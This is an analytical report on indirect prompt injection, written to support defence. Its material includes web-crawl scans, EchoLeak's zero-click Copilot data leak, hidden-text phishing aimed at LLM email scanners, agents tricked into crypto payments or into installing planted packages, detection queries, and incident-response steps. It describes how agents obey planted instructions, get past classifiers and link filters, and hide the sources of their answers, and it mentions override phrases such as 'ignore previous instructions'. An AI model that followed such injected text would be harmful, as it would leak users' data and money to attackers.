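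Data destruction made up 14.2% of the attacker aims that Palo Alto Networks recorded, a much larger share than in Khodayari and colleagues' collection. The two are hard to compare because Palo Alto Networks reports percentages without saying how common the pages are, and a security company's monitoring is not a random sample of the web. Adding up the companies' findings would also count some pages twice, because Forcepoint and Unit 42 both describe the $5,000 PayPal demand and a page whose metadata sends AI agents to a donation link.

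Visible text was the most common delivery method in Unit 42's data, at 37.8%. In one example, a line in the footer of a fake betting site recommended the site as the only trusted source. A filter that looked only for hidden text would miss all visible-text injections.

### Links that carry a ready-made prompt

In early 2026, Microsoft studied a different route, prompts carried in links. Most AI assistants accept a web address that contains a prompt, so clicking the link opens the assistant with the prompt already filled in. Some companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompt contains a request for a summary and another to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant has long-term memory and complies, its later recommendations may favour that company.

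Over 60 days, Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools can generate the links. If an accounts clerk clicked such a link in a supplier's newsletter, the clerk's AI assistant might recommend that supplier as the best choice months later. The instruction reaches the assistant as the clerk's own request, so marking outside text as untrusted would probably not help.

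Microsoft published three searches for customers of Defender for Office 365. One covers links in emails, one covers links in Teams messages, and the third lists users who clicked, provided that the company has switched on Safe Links, which checks links when someone clicks them. Each search works in the same way:

1. It selects links to sites whose names include an AI assistant, such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude.
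2. It extracts the prompt from the web address and decodes it.
3. It reports the link if the prompt contains a word such as "remember", "trusted", "future" or "cite".

As written, the searches go back a week, but analysts can extend them to 30 days and apply the same logic to web gateway logs. The word list is broad enough to match a harmless link requesting a summary of an article on the future of shipping, but an analyst can usually tell whether a link is harmless by reading one sentence. The search of clicks is the most useful for response because it identifies the people who should check what their assistant has stored.

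The Teams search covers a small part of a channel for which suppliers document hardly any checks. It finds prompts only inside links, and only after delivery, so it would miss an injection typed into a message.

### Scans since August 2026

A newer scan, Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), covers 584,107 copies of llms.txt, a file in which a site can openly describe its contents to language models. A strict search for classic injections matched ten files. The researchers read all ten and judged four to be genuine injections, including an instruction to bark like a dog and fetch another file. Another 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product.

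For the security company Signals Corps, Andrews (2026) searched the headers of 217 million responses from the September 2026 crawl (*Prompt injection in HTTP headers*). She found headers written for AI on 7,959 sites, but most only pointed to a resource such as llms.txt. Thirty sites sent injection attempts, and 22 of these were pranks. A week later the company reported injection attempts in the llms.txt files of two of 113,457 sites.

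Andrews also tested how Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent responded to such headers. The models did not act on the headers by default, but they complied in seven of nine runs after the user had asked them to follow the site's instructions. A company can therefore weaken a model's resistance with its own instructions, for example by telling an agent to do whatever a supplier's website requires.

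A third project found a danger that doesn't involve injection. Researchers at Pandex checked llms.txt and similar files on 6,214 domains belonging to large companies and defence contractors. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the files on 120 sites pointed to software packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and put up harmless packages that reported back when installed. A Fortune 500 company's system contacted the researchers within an hour.

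Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that an ordinary request to build a project from a supplier's documentation was enough to get agents to run such code. OpenAI's Luna and Sol models ran the package at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8, on a medium setting, ran it 30% of the time. In one case, somebody had already put real malware behind such a package name. The text that misled the agents was a normal installation instruction, so a search for injection phrases would not have flagged it.

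### What the scans missed

Most of these scans began with known phrases, which affects their conclusions as well as their counts. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found try to override the AI's task directly, but their list consisted largely of override phrases, so the search could hardly have found much else. They describe their count as a lower bound that may omit injections in other languages, in images and in disguised text.

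Common Crawl also skips most social media and pages behind logins, including many places where an employee's AI agent might work, such as supplier portals and customer forums. A site can also show an AI agent a different page from the one it shows a crawler. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the crawler as one. She did not find that these sites changed their pages as a result, but they have the information needed to do so.

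An archive cannot show whether any AI obeyed an injection. The closest evidence comes from two sites that the security company Zscaler investigated in July 2026. One posed as the home of a software library and contained hidden instructions telling AI agents to pay a licence fee in cryptocurrency. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that 4 of 26 models made the payment when Zscaler tested them in an isolated environment. The attacker's real wallet had received some money, but never the amount of the fee, so there was no sign that the attack had worked outside the test.

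### Articles about injection

A company that searches web pages for injection phrases will find many pages that warn about injection. Google says its early experiments produced an overwhelming number of false positives, mostly from research papers, teaching material and security articles. Three of the six false matches in Common Crawl's llms.txt study were also explanations, two of them on one engineer's blog about how language models work.

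Unit 42's own report quotes more than a dozen attacks and opens with a directive telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands below. A phrase matcher would very probably flag the quotations. An LLM judge asked whether the page contains instructions for an AI would have to answer yes, even though the directive is there to protect the reader.

In a random sample of the web, false positives are a small share of all pages. Khodayari and colleagues' phrases matched text on 20,350 of 1.2 billion pages, and 10,674 of those pages contained no injection. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.0009%, far below the 1% at which researchers often test classifiers. In a million pages, the phrases would flag about 17, and about 8 of those would contain an injection.

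Employees do not read a random sample of the web, though. Suppose 1,000 of the million pages a company's AI tools open are about AI security, and one in ten of these quotes a phrase on the list. That adds 100 false alarms to the 8 real ones. The security team would probably cause most of them, and in block mode the filter would stop the team's assistants from reading the material they need to research attacks.

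Exempting well-known security sites would remove many of these alarms, but some of those sites host text from strangers, for example in code repositories and comment sections. Google's second stage is safer because it checks whether the passage belongs in the document. It takes little compute when the first stage flags only a handful of pages per million. An attacker could still present a working injection as an example in a fake tutorial, so the company might let people open a doubtful page but withhold it from agents that can take actions.

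### Choosing what a web filter checks

The filter must check everything the AI tool passes to the model, which may include headers and comments that a browser never displays. The pages that most cloud chatbots fetch never pass through a gateway on the company's network.

Passing on only the text that a person would see would have removed at least 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. Stripping out the HTML tags is not enough, because it can keep white-on-white text while discarding the formatting that shows it is hidden. Passing on only visible text also removes some useful hidden material, such as image descriptions and the prices and opening hours that shops put in structured data.

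Lists of known templates and sites are easy to add. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages and found that 66% of those archived a year earlier already contained an injection, so a blocklist entry can stay useful for a long time. Blocking a whole site makes sense if its operator wrote the injection, but less so if the site is a job board where one advertiser did. Neither a template list nor a site list stops an attacker who puts new wording on a new site.

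Andrews advises companies to raise alerts on what an agent does after it fetches a page. In her scan, a detector that relied on header names would have wrongly flagged 910 sites. An alert on new software installations could have caught the Pandex packages, which contained no suspicious wording. Payment alerts need a low threshold, because the fake library asked for only a few dollars. Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose that amount to stay within an agent's spending limit and below the level that triggers a fraud alert.

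## Reports of prompt injection sent by email

Company email is private, so researchers can't search it as they do web archives. The evidence comes from individual messages that someone caught and chose to publish. Each report shows that an attack or attempt took place, but not how common attempts are. Most of those publishing the reports sell email security, which gives them a commercial reason to publicise the threat. They can also describe only the messages they noticed, which tend to be the ones their products stopped.

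### EchoLeak

The best-documented case is a demonstration by researchers. In January 2025, Aim Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, found that one email from any outside sender could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose confidential data. The attack required no click and worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, says that anything in Copilot's context could leak, including earlier chats and files it had fetched.

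Several protections failed in the same attack:

- Copilot's injection classifier let the email through, because it read like a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every kind of link.
- A browser rule that restricts where images can load from had a gap.
- Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, but the email persuaded it to leave this one out.

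Ravia says such an email is inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, partly because developers have few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

In EchoLeak, prevention failed as well as detection. The link filter and the image rule are preventive controls, which don't need to recognise an attack, and they failed because each left a route open.

Microsoft took about five months to deal with the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered that very long, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. It made the final fix that month on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, mentions that Copilot now strips some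 links and embedded images from outside content.

No source reports an attack on a customer. Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected customers. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft's security advisory also said nobody had exploited the flaw. Ravia knew of no victims, and in the official vulnerability record, copied by GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation. These statements may all rely on information from Microsoft, which runs the service and holds its logs. Neither Microsoft's statement to Goldman nor Ravia's account explains how the company checked for exploitation. Office 365 IT Pros describes an attacker sending the EchoLeak message, but in the detailed accounts only Aim's researchers send it.

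The discoverers' two accounts disagree about whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a shorter question-and-answer page, says companies could configure Copilot to ignore external email. Microsoft did not release its current rule for ignoring external email in preview until June 2026, a year after the disclosure.

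In another test, in October 2026, researchers at Salt Labs emailed hidden instructions to the AI agent Manus, which ran the code they contained and alerted its owner too late to stop it, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. Manus has since fixed the flaw.

### Emails aimed at the recipient's assistant

Criminals have also begun to target AI assistants by email. On 7 October 2026, Barracuda described a campaign aimed at both the recipient and their assistant. Mascellino reports that the sample looked like internal correspondence, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It had a password-protected attachment, which the person could open with a password given in the message, that led to stolen login details or malware. The email also contained hidden text that could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent.

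The two parts support each other. An employee who overlooks the email may still open it after an assistant has called it urgent. The email came from a public-sector domain and had a trusted spam score, which helped it pass filters that rely on sender reputation. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. Mascellino also lists Barracuda's invoice with the fake payment change among real-world examples, but gives no date, target or loss.

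An email can contain both a formatted version and a plain-text version of the same message, and most mail programs display the formatted one. Daniel Rapp of the email security company Proofpoint told IEEE Spectrum that some recent attacks used this to hide an injection in the plain text, with completely different text in the formatted version. He did not say how many. A structural check could compare the two versions without having to recognize the injection itself. It would have to tolerate small differences, because newsletter software often shortens the plain version.

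Attackers can also buy prompt injection tools. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that in July Proofpoint found services for creating malicious emails and PDFs, advertised from about $150 a month. Other tools targeted calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint also documented tests of a PDF that contained instructions for an AI agent to find spreadsheets and send them out. The advertisements don't show that the tools work. Several of the techniques were still experimental, and Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

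Reports by Sublime, another email security company, suggest that these attacks became more practical during 2026. In May, its researchers Bertiger and Wescott wrote that injections against agents that manage mailboxes were mostly proofs of concept, and would stay uncommon until such agents were widely used. By 26 October, Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* listed an invoice fraud campaign with an added injection aimed at email agents. The clerk's invoice also combined fraud with injection, but one campaign is little evidence of how many other companies should expect such attacks.

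Sublime uses "direct" for attacks on an assistant and "indirect" for attacks on a scanner. In the usual terminology both are indirect.

### Emails aimed at the scanner

Many prompt injections in email target the AI that decides whether to deliver the message, rather than the employee's assistant. If that scanner classifies a phishing email as harmless, the employee receives it and the attack continues as ordinary phishing, even at a company with no AI assistants. Such scanners are becoming more common. A 2026 report by the security company Mimecast found that 55% of surveyed organisations used AI for threat detection and real-time monitoring, up from 46% a year earlier, according to IT Brew.

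An early example is a phishing campaign from August 2025 that sent Gmail users warnings about expiring passwords. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, says that hidden text in the emails may have targeted automated analysis tools.

SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from 6 September 2025 that the security company StrongestLayer analysed. The email was a fake Booking.com invoice with a large block of invisible text. This text instructed any language model to classify the email as benign and supplied a ready-made risk assessment of "Low". It also contained irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that identify the language first. The attachment exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in 2022, then downloaded a second file containing another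 injection. The attacker had therefore prepared for AI checks of both the email and the malware.

The messages that Bertiger and Wescott found contained no instructions for the scanner. One was a fake cloud storage renewal that contained text from a real Adidas newsletter in a font of size zero. The other was a fake healthcare announcement with a passage from a romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The attacker apparently hoped that a large amount of harmless text would outweigh the suspicious part. A phrase matcher would find no override phrases in either message, and a judge would find no instructions to an AI. But formatting rules like those in the hireEZ CV detector would flag both passages, the first for its font size and the second for its colour, which is about 6 units from the background, within the limit of 15.

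These two emails fit the definition of prompt injection poorly, because their hidden text contains no instructions for the AI. The text resembles an older spam trick of padding messages with innocent words to mislead statistical filters. Bertiger and Wescott count the emails as injections because the hidden text steers an AI towards a wrong decision.

Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in the week of the interview. "We did not see it work," he said, though he could imagine a situation in which it would. His statement is more informative than most vendors' because a company that sells protection against injections gains little by saying that they fail, but it covers only the messages Sublime saw.

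*Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) describes a later phishing campaign with a more elaborate injection. The emails came from hijacked business accounts and linked to a supposed shared document. A passage below a long blank space imitated web browser data and was written as if an AI were describing its own rules. Scholten and Filar interpret the passage as an attempt to make a scanner overlook the phishing link, but they mention other possible uses for part of it, such as identifying the criminals' phishing software. The passage contains no request for a harmless verdict, so its purpose is less certain than that of the Booking.com text.

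The published code shows that this passage was in small, dark grey type. A person who scrolled down far enough could probably have read it, and a rule that looks for tiny or colour-matched text would probably have missed it. Sublime's system flagged the email because it detected the injection, a link that led from a Google address to a malicious site, a sender who had never written to the company before, and somebody else's unrelated conversation in the email.

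### When the scanner is a language model

A scanner built on a language model can be attacked through the text it checks, like any LLM judge. StrongestLayer's co-founder Muhammad Rizwan told SC Media that security tools often have extra training on threats and clean their input more thoroughly than a general chatbot does. He still considered them susceptible to the same types of attack.

Limiting permissions helps less here than it does with an assistant, because an attacker can benefit from a scanner's wrong verdict even if the scanner cannot access files or send mail. As Bertiger and Wescott point out, the AI does nothing outside its design when it reaches that verdict. A behavioural check would therefore find nothing unusual.

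The damage hidden text can do by misleading a language model depends on how much authority the company gives the model's verdict. In a cascade where a first filter flags 90% of attacks and a second check confirms 95% of those, the two together stop 85.5%. If the second check is a language model and hidden text causes it to confirm only half of the flagged attacks, the total falls to 45%. The company could instead act on everything the filter flags and use the model only to find attacks that the filter missed. Hidden text aimed at the model could then never lower the detection rate below 90%, but the model would no longer save work by clearing the filter's false alarms.

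A company can also control what the model reads. Microsoft says Defender can take a picture of a message, extract the visible text with OCR and analyse that text. Most of the newsletter and the novel would not appear in the picture, but the grey passage in the June campaign might.

Hidden text can also reveal an attack. Microsoft considers invisible tag characters a strong warning sign, outside a few legitimate uses such as flag emojis, because they are rare in ordinary mail. A scanner can count hidden text as evidence against a message without trusting its content.

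Wescott advises treating detection by a language model as one security layer among several. Tom Gould, of the consulting firm West Monroe, suggested to IT Brew that companies add reports from employees, human review of high-risk emails, and automatic alerts when a link or attachment behaves strangely. The most useful additions rely on facts that the email's wording can't change, such as where a link leads. These layers also fail. Barracuda's sample had a good sender reputation, and Scholten and Filar's emails came from real businesses whose accounts criminals had taken over. Combining layers still helps, because checking a link's destination can expose an email whose text fools an AI, and checking for invisible text can expose one sent from a reputable address.

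### The missing rate

None of these reports gives the share of company mail that contains an injection. Sublime reports a "few dozen" cases in a week but not how many messages it scanned. Bertiger and Wescott write that they see injections "in headline form", such as commands to ignore previous instructions, less than 1% of the time, but they don't say what this is a percentage of. It is probably a share of injections rather than of all email, because Scholten and Filar write that attempts to obtain a harmless verdict make up almost all the injections Sublime sees.

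The reported total also depends on what counts as an injection. It could be many times higher if phishing emails padded with a newsletter count than if only emails with instructions to an AI model do, so two companies could publish very different rates for the same mail.

Microsoft's search for invisible tag characters is the closest thing to a large count of these emails, but most of its millions of matches were ordinary phishing. The matches stayed high on weekdays for about three months and fell sharply after 15 May 2026. The phishing campaign continued with other methods, so a chart of the matches might have wrongly suggested that defenders had stopped a wave of attacks on AI.

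A company can't easily calculate the rate from its own alerts either. If a is the share of messages that a detector flags, d its detection rate and f its false-positive rate, the base rate is

p = (a − f) / (d − f)

If 8 in a million messages contain injections, a detector with a detection rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 1.0006% of messages, and the formula gives the correct base rate. But if the false-positive rate is really 1.01% and the company believes it is 1%, the formula gives about 131 in a million, which is sixteen times too high. People therefore have to read the flagged messages and count the real injections, although this count still omits any that the detector missed.

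### Confirmed losses

None of the email cases below includes a confirmed loss, as of early December 2026.

| Case | Intended effect | Who or what noticed it | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Copilot discloses company data | Aim's researchers, who built the attack | None; Microsoft says no customer was affected |
| Fake Booking.com invoice, September 2025 | The scanner rates malware as benign | StrongestLayer's analysts | No victim reported |
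| Phishing padded with a newsletter or novel, May 2026 | The scanner mistakes it for harmless mail | Sublime's scanner | None; Sublime caught both examples |
| Shared-document phishing, June 2026 | The scanner overlooks the link | Sublime's scanner | None; Sublime flagged the emails |
| Email to both person and assistant, October 2026 | The assistant makes phishing look legitimate or urgent | Barracuda's analysts | No victim reported |

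One public record, the OECD AI incident database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), does claim that the websites Zscaler investigated caused financial losses. Its summary is labelled as AI-generated. SC Media reported that the attacker's wallet never received the amount of the fee, so the entry is weak evidence that an injection cost anybody money.

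There may have been losses even though none have been confirmed. Companies often keep fraud private, and a victim may not know that an injection played a part. EchoLeak could hide its source from the user, who would have seen at most a broken image. Emails with two targets are especially hard to classify, because an employee who opens the attachment may have fallen for the ordinary phishing without reading a summary.

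To attribute a loss to the injection, investigators would have to show that the assistant read the message, that the hidden text changed what it wrote or did, and that this change led to the loss. If the clerk paid the false invoice, investigators could use Copilot's audit log to establish that the assistant read the message. The log omits the text of answers, so they would need a saved copy of her summary to show that the hidden text changed it. Showing that the change led to the payment would depend largely on whether she remembered why she had paid that day.

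## What guidance and surveys say about responding to alerts

Government agencies and large operators recommend monitoring as well as prevention because they expect some injections to get through. They base this advice mainly on reasoning and experience, and publish few measurements of how well responses to alerts work.

### Why official bodies recommend monitoring

Microsoft tells companies to "design systems with the expectation that some attacks will succeed." Much of the monitoring it recommends focuses on an agent's behaviour. Plan drift detection checks whether the agent's steps still fit its task. Critic agents, which are separate models, audit inputs and outputs as the work proceeds. Tool chain analysis looks for risky sequences of actions, such as opening a private file and then contacting an outside address.

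David C calls prompt injection a residual risk that no product can fully remove. He advises developers to work out at the design stage what an attacker might want from the system and what its normal activity looks like, so that logs can reveal departures from it. He says failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. He also notes that SQL injection led to a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer defaults arrived. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

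*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends monitoring an agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs. Australia's national cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC, published it with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then uses the agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

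The agencies advise companies to compare an agent's own reports with independent system logs, and to deny agents write access to those logs. They acknowledge that agents' logs can be very large and repetitive, which makes it hard to find useful signals.

The US standards institute, NIST, sorts 106 security outcomes into three priority levels in its preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025). For protecting AI systems, the top level includes monitoring software while it runs, because AI can write and execute its own code and so "new monitoring is needed to track actions taken by AI". Finding an incident's root cause and preserving its data are also in the top level, while containing the incident is in the second. NIST describes these rankings as subjective judgements based on observation and expertise. They may change, since the draft drew more than 1,400 comments and NIST was still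 seeking views on the technical content in the spring, through its *Discussion Essay* (2026).

Investigators of prompt injection also need to keep the text of prompts. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) from OWASP, a software security group, says that "prompts themselves become indicators of compromise", so investigators have to study wording as well as network traffic and system logs. Copilot's audit log alone would not give them that wording.

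### Responding to one alert

Suppose the accounts clerk uses an agent that can send email and has long-term memory. A supplier's invoice contains hidden instructions to email the supplier's bank details to an outside address and to remember a new account number for future payments. The agent does both, and a minute later a behavioural check alerts the security operations team.

#### Pausing the agent and confirming the attack

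If the agent is still running, the analyst should pause it before investigating. A pause is easy to reverse and destroys no evidence. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to ask early whether an incident is ongoing and whether the agent has broad permissions.

To confirm the attack, the analyst compares the hidden text with the agent's actions. If the agent emailed the address in the hidden text just after reading the invoice, that would be strong evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, also has analysts classify the attack and identify the affected users and data. If the alert is false, the analyst restarts the agent and the clerk loses a few minutes.

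The coalition advises copying evidence before containment. The copies should include the agent's raw output, because a model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, leaving investigators unable to recreate what happened. Under this advice, responders can pause the agent before copying the evidence, but should not delete the email or clear the memory until afterward.

#### Removing the message and limiting access

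The analyst keeps one copy of the invoice as evidence and removes the others from employees' mailboxes. A search for the original sender could miss forwarded copies, so the analyst should also search for the hidden text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes the aim as preventing an assistant from retrieving the malicious email, document or web address again. A search index or saved summary might still contain the text after the email is removed.

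The centre suggests switching off a misused agent's tools or making them read-only, and requiring approval for high-impact actions. With read-only tools, the agent could still summarise the clerk's mail during the investigation but could not send anything.

#### Checking actions and memory

Next, the team lists what the agent did after reading the invoice: messages it sent, records it changed and files it opened. The team can reverse some of these actions, for instance by restoring an earlier version of a supplier's record if the company kept one.

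The assistant's memory needs a separate check. David Kasabji told IT Pro that an assistant may recall a planted fact and act on it weeks later in an unrelated conversation. Here, the clerk could pay next month's genuine invoice into the attacker's account, long after the team had deleted the email. Kasabji said most of these attacks so far have been demonstrations by researchers rather than attacks by criminals.

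The Coalition for Secure AI provides a sample procedure for poisoned memory:

1. Software flags suspicious new entries and suspends access to that part of the memory.
2. Analysts receive a snapshot of the memory, the agent's logs and the suspected attack.
3. They compare the entries with earlier, harmless ones.
4. They delete or relabel the malicious entries, and reset the agent if the attack affected how it plans.

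This is much easier if every memory records its source and date, as Kasabji recommends. The team could then delete everything that came from the invoice. Without that information, the team might have to clear the whole memory, including the clerk's legitimate preferences.

#### Revoking credentials and telling others

An agent connects to mail and other systems with tokens, which work like passwords. Pausing the agent does not stop an attacker who has copied a token from using it elsewhere, so the team revokes the old tokens and issues new ones. If the logs in the invoice example show that no token leaked, replacing the tokens is a precaution.

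The company should also warn the supplier, who can watch for fraud. The company may also have to notify regulators, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends getting legal advice because reporting rules and deadlines vary between countries and industries. NIST suggests coordinating with the AI provider, which may hold records the company cannot see.

#### Adding a rule and testing it

Finally, the team adds a rule against this attack, such as one that blocks the outside address or strips zero-size text. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends trying to reproduce the attack before restoring the service, then bringing functions back in phases under closer monitoring.

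One failed attempt to reproduce the attack proves little because the model's answers vary. If the injection had worked 10% of the time, a single attempt would fail 90% of the time even without the new rule. The team would need 29 independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. A rule that blocks the outside address in software needs fewer tests because its result doesn't depend on the model.

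The table separates the steps that can undo harm from those that only limit it.

| Step | Harm already done | Further harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent or its tools | No effect | Stops that agent from acting |
| Remove copies of the email | No effect | Protects people whose assistants have not read it |
| Reverse the agent's actions | Restores records and files; may stop a pending payment | Keeps colleagues from relying on false records |
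| Clean the memory | Removes the false account number | Prevents later payments to that account |
| Revoke credentials | No effect on data already copied | Makes stolen tokens useless |
| Add a rule | No effect | Blocks the same attack, until someone finds a way around the rule |

No step recovers the bank details. Once they have reached the attacker's server, the company can only reduce what the attacker gains from them.

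### How Google turns a new attack into a block

Google's account of its Workspace defences shows how one attack can lead to protection against similar ones. According to Gavish, Google learns of new attacks from its own testers, automated attack software, outside researchers who earn rewards for reports, and public disclosures. It then works through these stages:

1. Staff reproduce the attack, check that it is new, classify its technique and impact, and assign it to an owner in a central catalogue.
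2. If the threat is immediate, they change a setting in the policy engine. This software holds the rules on tool calls, web addresses and the order in which an agent may use its tools. The fix may be a simple text pattern that blocks the attack.
3. Software generates many variants of the attack.
4. Google uses some variants to retrain its classifiers and keeps others for testing. It also revises the instructions for its LLM-based defences and trains Gemini itself to ignore such commands.
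5. Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without the new defence, and compares the results.

David C distrusts filters like text patterns, but a pattern makes more sense as a temporary measure. Adding one is a configuration change, so it takes effect sooner than retraining, which is meant to cover reworded versions of the attack. That speed is valuable, given that Microsoft took about five months to fix EchoLeak.

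Gavish does not say how long either stage takes, so readers cannot tell how long customers depend on the narrow fix. He reports that training Gemini reduced the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient, but he gives no rates. He also does not say whether variants of one attack can appear in both the training and the test data. If they can, the test results would overstate how well the defences handle a new attack.

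Gavish does not list alerts from customers' live traffic among the sources of new attacks, so a company that discovers a new injection may have to report it for other customers to benefit. The company can also run the cycle itself on a small scale by blocking the sender's technique the same day, then keeping the email and some reworded copies to test its detectors. Companies see few real injections, so each confirmed one is useful for this.

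### What the surveys measure

A 2025 McKinsey survey cited by OWASP found that fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. OWASP doesn't describe the sample or give the wording of the question. "Working to reduce" could mean anything from a staff policy to constant monitoring, so the figure is at best a loose upper limit on how many organisations monitored their AI systems. The survey also predates products such as Defender's email check, which appeared in July 2026.

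Mimecast's figure of 55% concerns organisations that use AI as a security tool, which they can do without checking their own assistants for injections.

Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, consultants at Deloitte Italy, write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that most security organisations have well-developed procedures for ransomware and hijacked accounts, but very few have one for a successful injection against an AI assistant. This is their professional opinion, and they give no figure for it.

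None of these three sources measures how long companies take to notice an injection or how many alerts they leave uninvestigated. Surveys that ask about "AI incidents" are also hard to interpret because, according to OWASP, the term has no widely accepted definition. OWASP's own definition is broad enough to include an Air Canada chatbot that told a passenger the wrong fare policy. A company that reports an AI incident might mean a mistake like that, and it might leave out an injection that its assistant ignored, since no harm followed.

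Average response times can also be misleading if they cover only the alerts that someone investigated. If a team handles 60 of 100 alerts in 20 minutes each and never opens the other 40, its average response time is 20 minutes, but an alert has only a 60% chance of getting any response. A company can avoid this problem by recording when each suspicious message arrived, when the detector flagged it, and when, if ever, someone acted. Planting test injections would also show how long staff take to notice an attack that no detector flags.

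### Whether people can respond in time

An agent can read an email, open a file and send its contents to an outsider within seconds. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents' processes "can outpace human monitoring capability", and NIST says that incidents started by AI can move at "faster-than-human speeds". Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026), a post by a company that sells cyber risk services, estimates that a competent team can revoke tokens and cut an agent's outgoing connections in minutes. Working out what the agent did takes longer. One objection to alerts is therefore that they only record a loss, since a theft that takes seconds is over before a team can respond.

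#### Letting software act first

NIST concludes that containment matters more at these speeds, although the methods stay the same. The six agencies recommend software that pauses an agent or reduces its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In a sample procedure from the Coalition for Secure AI, software filters a malicious document or switches off a compromised agent before alerting the security team. Analysts can then look for other recipients of the attack and decide whether to restore the agent.

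A false alarm that triggers an automatic pause interrupts legitimate work, as it does in block mode. An outsider who learned what text triggers a pause could also send it deliberately, for example to stop the accounts department's agent at the end of the month.

A company can limit these drawbacks by reserving automatic pauses for actions that are hard to reverse. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise classifying actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also advise that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. The clerk's agent could then summarise a suspicious email and record the alert, but would have to wait for approval before sending anything to a new outside address.

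#### Protecting later victims

An alert that comes too late for one employee may still help others. Suppose an attacker sends the same injected email to 200 employees, and each assistant that reads it has a 1% chance of obeying. The employees' requests for summaries are spread evenly over four hours. The first summary sets off an alert, and the team removes every copy half an hour later.

By then, about 25 assistants have read the email. The chance that at least one has followed its instructions is 22%, compared with 87% if all 200 had read it. If the assistants process mail automatically as soon as it arrives, all 200 read it within moments and removing the copies prevents nothing. The value of a human response therefore depends partly on when the assistants process mail, which the company may be able to control.

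Attackers who fail at first also give defenders more chances to block them. Some successful attacks take time to cause harm. If the team finds the false account number in the agent's memory the next day, that is probably well before the clerk pays the next invoice.

These responses do not help the first victim of a single email that takes effect immediately, unless software stops the action. For that case, the agencies recommend requiring human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information, which would rule out giving the clerk's agent access to suppliers' bank details.
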